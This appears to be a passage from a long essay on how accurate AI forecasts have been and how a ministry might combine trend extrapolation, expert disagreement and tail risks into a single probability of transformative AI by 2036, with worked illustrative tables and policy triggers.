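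Forecasters of AI, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of several other groups.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
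| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

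Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and still far too low. He did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 seems on track. AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts, even though its dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what they expected in six months would take six to 18.

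The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, as Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* reports. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams lists followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

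Skill on other questions did not prevent this error. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Yet a few months before the OpenAI solution, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 at 5%.

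### Superforecasters and experts compared

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants and produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, allows a comparison of forecasts with outcomes over about three years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The first four rows of the table below give the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve. The last two rows compare median forecasts for 2024 with the outcome.

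| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition maths | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
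| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on AI and on two climate technologies, hydrogen and carbon capture. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for the climate technologies. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

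The AI rows are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than they look, because faster general progress in AI would raise all four scores together. If the questions were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, which comes from dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four results. If the four rows amount to one surprise, the factor is only two to four.

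The superforecasters have since changed their views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made in April and May 2026 of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. For an 80% horizon of eight hours, the superforecasters' median date was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. On both questions the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts had expected faster progress in AI.

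Some forecasts of AI were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. In an older survey, 352 AI researchers made forecasts covering 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* described their forecast of the overall pace as "just right". Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

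One misjudgment about the trend can also account for many of the recent errors, so they are not independent failures. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale.

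### Why both findings can hold

Merrill and colleagues tested models on growth trends that usually broke during the forecast period. The growth in AI's test scores, time horizons and revenue has not broken so far. A forecaster who extended every steep trend would therefore have done badly on their tests but well on AI to date.

The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. In the measles data at 16 weeks, 90% of outcomes should have fallen below the models' 90th percentiles, but only 21% did. Most of these forecasts were too low, as most forecasts of AI have been. The more capable models set higher 90th percentiles and came closer to the correct share. Their average score was still worse because their forecasts were sometimes too high by a huge amount.

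The balance between these errors depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose the fabricator's sales double every year, but each year there is a 15% chance that growth stops for good. Hugh always forecasts that the doubling will continue. He is right 85% of the time one year ahead, 44% of the time five years ahead and 20% of the time ten years ahead. If growth stops after three doublings, his ten-year forecast is 128 times too high. Petra always forecasts no growth and is right only 15% of the time, however far ahead she looks. A good ten-year forecast has to give substantial probability both to sales staying at today's level and to sales a thousand times higher.

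### What a few years can show about decades

Five years of unbroken growth would be weak evidence about whether Hugh's trend will last. If the chance of a break is 15% a year, the trend has a 44% chance of surviving five years, compared with 77% if the yearly chance is 5%. Five good years are therefore less than twice as likely with the sturdier trend, even though its chance of surviving thirty years is 21% and the other's is less than 1%.

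A short record is more useful for finding other faults. If only half of the outcomes over many separate questions fall within a forecaster's 80% ranges, the ranges are too narrow, and we have no reason to trust their ranges for 2050. Hindcasts have tested forecast ranges for technology costs in this way.

Directly grading old long-range forecasts would be better still, but Muehlhauser found obstacles besides vague wording. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources had figures for other years and not for 2000, and it was unclear what counted as a city. Forecasters can also build a good record from easy forecasts, such as that world population will be above 5 billion in ten years, so a record means little unless it can be compared with the results of a simple method. Few of the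 old exercises allow such a comparison.

Graders can also make errors. In 1978 someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990, and the actual figure was 58.5%. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned counted this as a failure because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and employment had already reached 55% in 1985.

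Muehlhauser considered Tetlock's earlier research on political experts the closest thing to a sound test of long-range forecasting, although its "long-term" forecasts mostly looked only three to five years ahead. Accuracy declined only modestly over that range, though people often cite the research as showing that it falls towards chance. On average, the experts' probabilities differed from how often events happened by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 points for the longer ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted was already low for the shorter forecasts, at about 16%, and fell to about 13% for the longer ones.

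In Tetlock's later tournaments, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at picking the more likely answer, while superforecasters still did substantially better. A 2015 study, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. Muehlhauser thinks these results are compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but extending them to ten years extrapolates far beyond the data.

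The 2022 tournament provides later evidence on whether short-term forecasting skill is related to long-term judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even that did not clearly beat the trend.

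Recent forecasting errors are a good reason to give earlier dates for AGI more probability than the panel did, but we can't calculate an exact correction from them. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. AI researchers overestimated the wait for a major mathematical result by a factor of more than 15. Applying the same correction to the experts' median, by dividing the remaining 24 years by 15, would put AGI in 2028. But forecasts of GDP and employment have needed no correction so far, and AGI as the panel defines it depends on office work across the whole economy as well as on hard maths.

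The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament will arrive in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Naming a judge is one way to avoid vague wording, which Muehlhauser also describes, but this makes the forecast partly about the judge. Superforecasters gave a yes from Bostrom a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, whereas a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 10%.

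## Combining the methods into one forecast and acting on it

Suppose a ministry has to set its budget this winter and can't wait until 2030 for the tournament's next answers. It asks Petra and Hugh for a single probability of transformative AI by the end of 2036. They agree to count AI as transformative once it has doubled the world's rate of technological progress, one of Toby Ord's examples. Petra wants to extend a trend, and Hugh wants to allow for changes that no trend would show.

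Forecasters can use a mixture to both extrapolate beyond the data and allow for tail risks. They list cases that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. They give each case a weight, which is the probability that it happens, and estimate the chance of transformative AI if it does. They then multiply these two numbers for each case and add the results to get the overall probability of transformative AI.

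### Four cases and one total

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose surveys of laboratories show that AI makes technological progress 1% faster in 2026 than it would otherwise be, and that this boost has doubled every two years. Five more doublings would bring it to 32% by 2036, about a third of the 100% that Petra and Hugh require. But a ten-year extrapolation from a short record can easily be wrong by a factor of three. If the typical error is a factor of four, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the boost has about a 20% chance of reaching 100%.

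Petra repeats the calculation for a slowdown, in which the boost doubles every four years, and Hugh repeats it for an acceleration, in which the boost doubles every 1.2 years. Hugh also adds a case for events that neither of them has modelled, such as a worldwide ban or a completely new kind of AI system. They cannot calculate the probability of that case, so they use a range.

| Case | Boost in 2036 | Weight | Chance of transformative AI | Contribution |
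|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 32% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Trend slows | 6% | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Trend accelerates | About 320% | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Something unmodelled | Unknown | 5% | 10% to 50% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Total | | 100% | | 21% to 23% |

If Petra had used only the first two cases, she would have divided their 12.5% contribution by their combined weight of 85% and published a forecast of about 15%. Acceleration has a weight of only 10%, but it accounts for over a third of the total.

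The range of 21% to 23% looks precise because only one input varies. The next table shows the effect of changing each of the other inputs separately. When a change gives one case more weight, we subtract that weight from the case in which the trend continues.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Weight on acceleration rises from 10% to 20% | 27% to 29% |
| Weight on a slowdown rises from 25% to 35% | 19% to 21% |
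| Weight on something unmodelled rises from 5% to 15% | 20% to 26% |
| Chance if the trend continues rises from 20% to 30% | 27% to 29% |
| Chance if the trend slows rises from 2% to 10% | 23% to 25% |

The total changes most when weight moves between cases whose chances are far apart, or when the chance changes in a case with a large weight. Petra and Hugh should therefore spend their time on the weight for acceleration and on the chance of transformative AI if the trend continues. If that weight varies from 3% to 25% and that chance from 10% to 30%, the total ranges from about 10% to 36%.

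### Setting the weights

The length of the record gives a starting point for the first weight, the 60% on the trend continuing. If the boost has doubled steadily for seven years, about as long as METR's record of time horizons, Lindy's law gives the trend a 41% chance of lasting ten more. By that reasoning, 60% is too high. But cutting it to 41% and sharing the rest among the other cases in the same proportions gives a total of 21% to 24%, because the extra weight on acceleration offsets the extra weight on a slowdown. The total depends much more on whether a break is likely to be an acceleration or a slowdown than on the chance of a break.

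Only causal reasons can help set the weights on a slowdown and an acceleration. The best reason to expect a slowdown is that training runs are taking up a growing share of the world's AI chips. The best reason to expect an acceleration is METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Sarma and colleagues add that automating more of AI research may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. These are reasons to keep the weight on acceleration well below half, but they don't show whether it should be 5% or 25%.

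Disagreement among informed people is a reason to widen the forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variance in forecasts. A ministry that consults one expert therefore gets only about half of that variance, even if that expert is open about their own uncertainty. Including the disagreement between experts makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

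Deciding whose opinion should count for more is harder. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but that nobody has evidence on which kind of expertise matters more for AGI. Among the signals themselves, they rate trends in computing power and investment high for consistency and independence, and they rate specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic effects low. Petra and Hugh could therefore base their cases on computing power and investment, and use other people's dates only as a check.

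The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a mixture of the project's three forecasts of the Automated Coder, with the most weight on coding uplift. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, lowered these by hand to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems. The model-error formula gives the same figures if the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the probabilities if it is wrong are 20% and 40%. Writing the adjustment this way would let critics challenge each part of it.

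The project's forecasters also state that their figures assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments. A ministry that wants the actual probability of the event has to allow for such a slowdown. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that governments will delay the Automated Coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60% falls to 45%.

### Ord's case for broad distributions

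In 2026 Ord argued that people should stop asking whether AI timelines are short or long and adopt broad ones, with forecast distributions spread over decades. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow distribution has to believe that almost all the experts who disagree are wrong, even though they have different evidence and come from different fields.

His second reason is that the experts' distributions are broad. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, the year he thinks most likely. He puts the chance of it happening in the current US presidential term at 28%, in the next at 35%, in the one after that at 13% and in later ones at 24%. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

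The table compares his forecast with Ord's and with the one the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 from the experts on its panel.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% between 2027 and some year after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% between 3 and 100 years away |
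| Panel's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | 50% between 2039 and 2065 |

The institute counts a system as AGI if it outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost.

The condition "if it arrives before 2100" is easy to overlook. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the probability of AGI by 2039 is 80% of 25%, or about 20%, and by 2050 it is about 40%. The date by which AGI is as likely as not is then roughly 2057. (This combines the medians of two separate questions, so it may not match any one expert's view.)

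The same panel seems much less cautious about AI's likely impact by 2040, which it rated on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance to AGI by 2039. Both answers can be right, since AI could change society enormously while still failing at some occupations, but a ministry could quote either figure as the panel's view of transformative AI.

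Ord is right that a single year misrepresents all these forecasts, but broad distributions can still disagree strongly. Kokotajlo gives a 76% chance that AI will match top experts by January 2037, while the typical panel expert gives AGI less than a 20% chance by then. Weighting the two equally would give between 38% and 48%, about twice what Petra and Hugh got. The disagreement is a good reason to include both views, but it doesn't show that they deserve equal weight.

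### Whether early dates deserve extra attention

A reader who accepted most of Ord's argument replied that most people working on AI risks should still concentrate on short timelines. The reader argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that AI is probably more dangerous if it arrives early. The reader also thought that work aimed at an early arrival would usually remain useful if AI came late, but that work aimed at a late arrival would be less useful if AI came early.

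This argument is about where effort does the most good, so it shouldn't change the forecast. Someone who moves the forecast earlier because early arrival matters more, and then also prioritizes early arrival, counts the same consideration twice. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. On that estimate, a project that helps only if AI arrives by then must do four times as much good when it helps to match the expected value of a project that helps only if AI arrives later. The reader put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, and on that figure the two projects would only have to do equal good.

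Ord agrees that governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but he thinks specialists may already be neglecting slower work. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. His forecast gives a one in five chance that it would come too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that a project of five to ten years that looks like someone's best option would still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

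Neither side offers data to support its judgment about whether the effort is four times as effective in the early case. A ministry has less need to settle the question than a single researcher does, because it can pay for both kinds of work.

### A decision that depends on the tail

Suppose the ministry could spend $1 billion on manual controls for the power grid, so that engineers could keep it running if its AI systems failed. A long nationwide blackout would do $1 trillion of damage, and the controls would halve that.

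| Chance of such a blackout | Expected saving | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | Yes |
| 0.2% | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 0.01% | $50 million | No |

Suppose an engineering model gives a 0.01% chance of a blackout, which is too low to justify buying the controls, but the chance would be 10% if the model were wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the total risk is about 0.11%, and the controls still aren't worth buying. If there is a 5% chance, the total risk is about 0.5%, and they are worth buying. The decision depends on how far the ministry trusts the model, which the ministry can't work out from the model itself.

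A better estimate of the tail risk can be worth a lot of money. If the ministry thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the average risk is about 0.5%, and buying the controls brings an expected net gain of about $1.5 billion. If research could show which figure was right, the ministry would buy the controls only when the risk was 1%, and its expected gain would rise to $2 billion. It should be willing to pay up to about $475 million for that research.

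Matt Clancy, then at Open Philanthropy, faced the same difficulty with a much larger decision in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He asked whether it is good to speed up science, which makes people healthier and richer but may also help someone engineer a deadly virus. Leaving extinction aside, he found that the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers raise the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. He estimated the danger from the 2022 tournament's forecasts, which implied increases well below that limit.

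Including the risk of extinction changes the result. Clancy estimates that the forecasts of the tournament's experts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as those of its superforecasters. If he uses the experts' figure and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of current welfare, one version of his model implies that we shouldn't speed up science. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth far more for the same conclusion to hold.

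The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about more extreme catastrophes. For a less extreme one, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the experts' median probabilities were only about three to five times the superforecasters'.

| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
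| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's resolved questions do little to help choose between the groups. The choice matters less for a vaccine factory, which would be useful against the pandemics that both groups consider reasonably likely.

### Contingency plans and triggers

Governments often prepare for events whose probability they can't agree on. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and work out a response to each without first settling how likely it is. The same report recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a particular policy, because an official can't tell from a 20% probability alone what any action would achieve.

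They also divide policies by how much they depend on timing. Expertise in testing AI systems is useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so governments should pay for it now. Strict safety rules that make sense only if AGI is near should include a plan for review.

| Policy | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | AI systems demonstrate a dangerous ability, even before release |
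| Support for research and skills | Nothing in particular, since it should continue whatever the timeline |
| Help for displaced workers | Effects on jobs, wages and productivity |

Governments need to do some of the preparation for the last row early, because unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to legislate and set up. A government that waits for mass layoffs before designing them will be too late.

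Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise plans that assume a long timeline if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close. At the current pace, in the first half of 2027 the best systems will complete tasks of two to four weeks about 50% of the time. But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate, so officials could disagree about whether 50% is enough. The second trigger depends on figures that only AI companies hold.

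Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Nobody can specify in advance exactly what a milestone will mean. But a trigger that only prompts officials to think again is easy to ignore. The ministry could commit to holding a review when a trigger is met, without committing to the result, by naming the official who must report and setting a deadline of, say, 30 days. It should also check the indicators more than once a year, since a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold between annual reviews.

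Preparing too much can also do harm. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument from catastrophe could justify almost any level of spending if taken far enough. Contingency planning avoids part of this problem because writing a plan costs much less than carrying it out. But a ministry that has to buy something expensive in advance still needs a rough probability of the danger.

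### Resilience

Another response is to make society better able to cope with whatever happens. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends it as the central aim of AI policy because experts disagree so much about the future. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change.

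*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that this slow pace doesn't protect anyone from misuse. A company has to reorganise its work before it gains much from AI, but a criminal can use a new ability at once. Serious harm from misuse could therefore come well before AI doubles the rate of technological progress, so the ministry shouldn't take Petra and Hugh's 21% to 23% as a reason to worry less about it.

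The essay recommends resilience over restrictions on what AI companies may release. Limits on nuclear weapons work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and freely downloadable models follow the leading ones within months. Governments would have to keep tightening the restrictions, which would fall mainly on people who had done nothing wrong. The essay argues that if restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for its arrival.

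This argument is persuasive for harms that people can repair or block, such as cyberattacks. A hospital with offline backups is safer whether the attacker's AI system comes from California or China or runs on a home computer. But a few months' delay can also help if defenders use the time, and the essay acknowledges that testing models before release could provide that delay.

Resilience is much weaker against a harm that leaves nobody to recover. It may also come too late if AI development accelerates, because ordinary institutions would still have to build it at their usual speed. Petra and Hugh gave acceleration a weight of only 10%, but it supplied over a third of their total. A ministry that relied on resilience alone would be least prepared for acceleration, so it also needs ways to slow or contain AI systems at short notice.

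The word "resilience" is vague. The more than 50 experts who gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* couldn't entirely agree on a definition. Backup teams use it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has damaged it, while governance teams use it to mean having proof to show a regulator. A ministry can avoid this vagueness by setting a target for each service, such as the number of days a hospital must be able to operate without its computers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which casts doubt on precise-looking probabilities of catastrophe, similarly recommends examining the actual pathways to disaster.

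### A one-page form for publishing a forecast

The ministry needs to know which parts of the forecast are based on data, whichever responses it chooses. Petra and Hugh could publish their forecast on one page, with a line for each kind of evidence and another for what they left out.

The last two lines of the form show how new evidence would change the result. A sign that is ten times as likely if the trend is accelerating as in any other case would raise the weight on acceleration from 10% to about 53%, shrink the other weights in proportion, and raise the total to about 50%. A sign ten times as likely under a slowdown would lower the total to about 8%.

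| Line | Petra and Hugh's entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Event | By 31 December 2036, AI has doubled the world's rate of technological progress, in the judgment of a named panel |
| Forecast | 21% to 23%, or about 10% to 36% if the two most important inputs vary |
| Measured | AI's boost to technological progress in seven yearly surveys, ending at 1% in 2026 |
| Extended | The boost doubles every two years until 2036, which is three years further ahead than the record reaches back |
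| Reasoned | All four weights, the speeds of a slowdown and an acceleration, and the range for unmodelled events |
| Excluded | Whether the change would be good or bad, including any probability of human extinction. Misuse of AI could do serious harm before 2036 even if the event never happens |
| What would raise it | Expert reviewers regularly accept research papers that AI agents wrote without help: about 50% |
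| What would lower it | The boost grows by less than a fifth a year for three years running: about 8% |
| Next review | December 2027, or within 30 days of either sign |

Many people will see only a headline and may read a single date as a promise. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Petra and Hugh could write that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and that reasonable changes to their assumptions would put the chance anywhere from one in ten to one in three.
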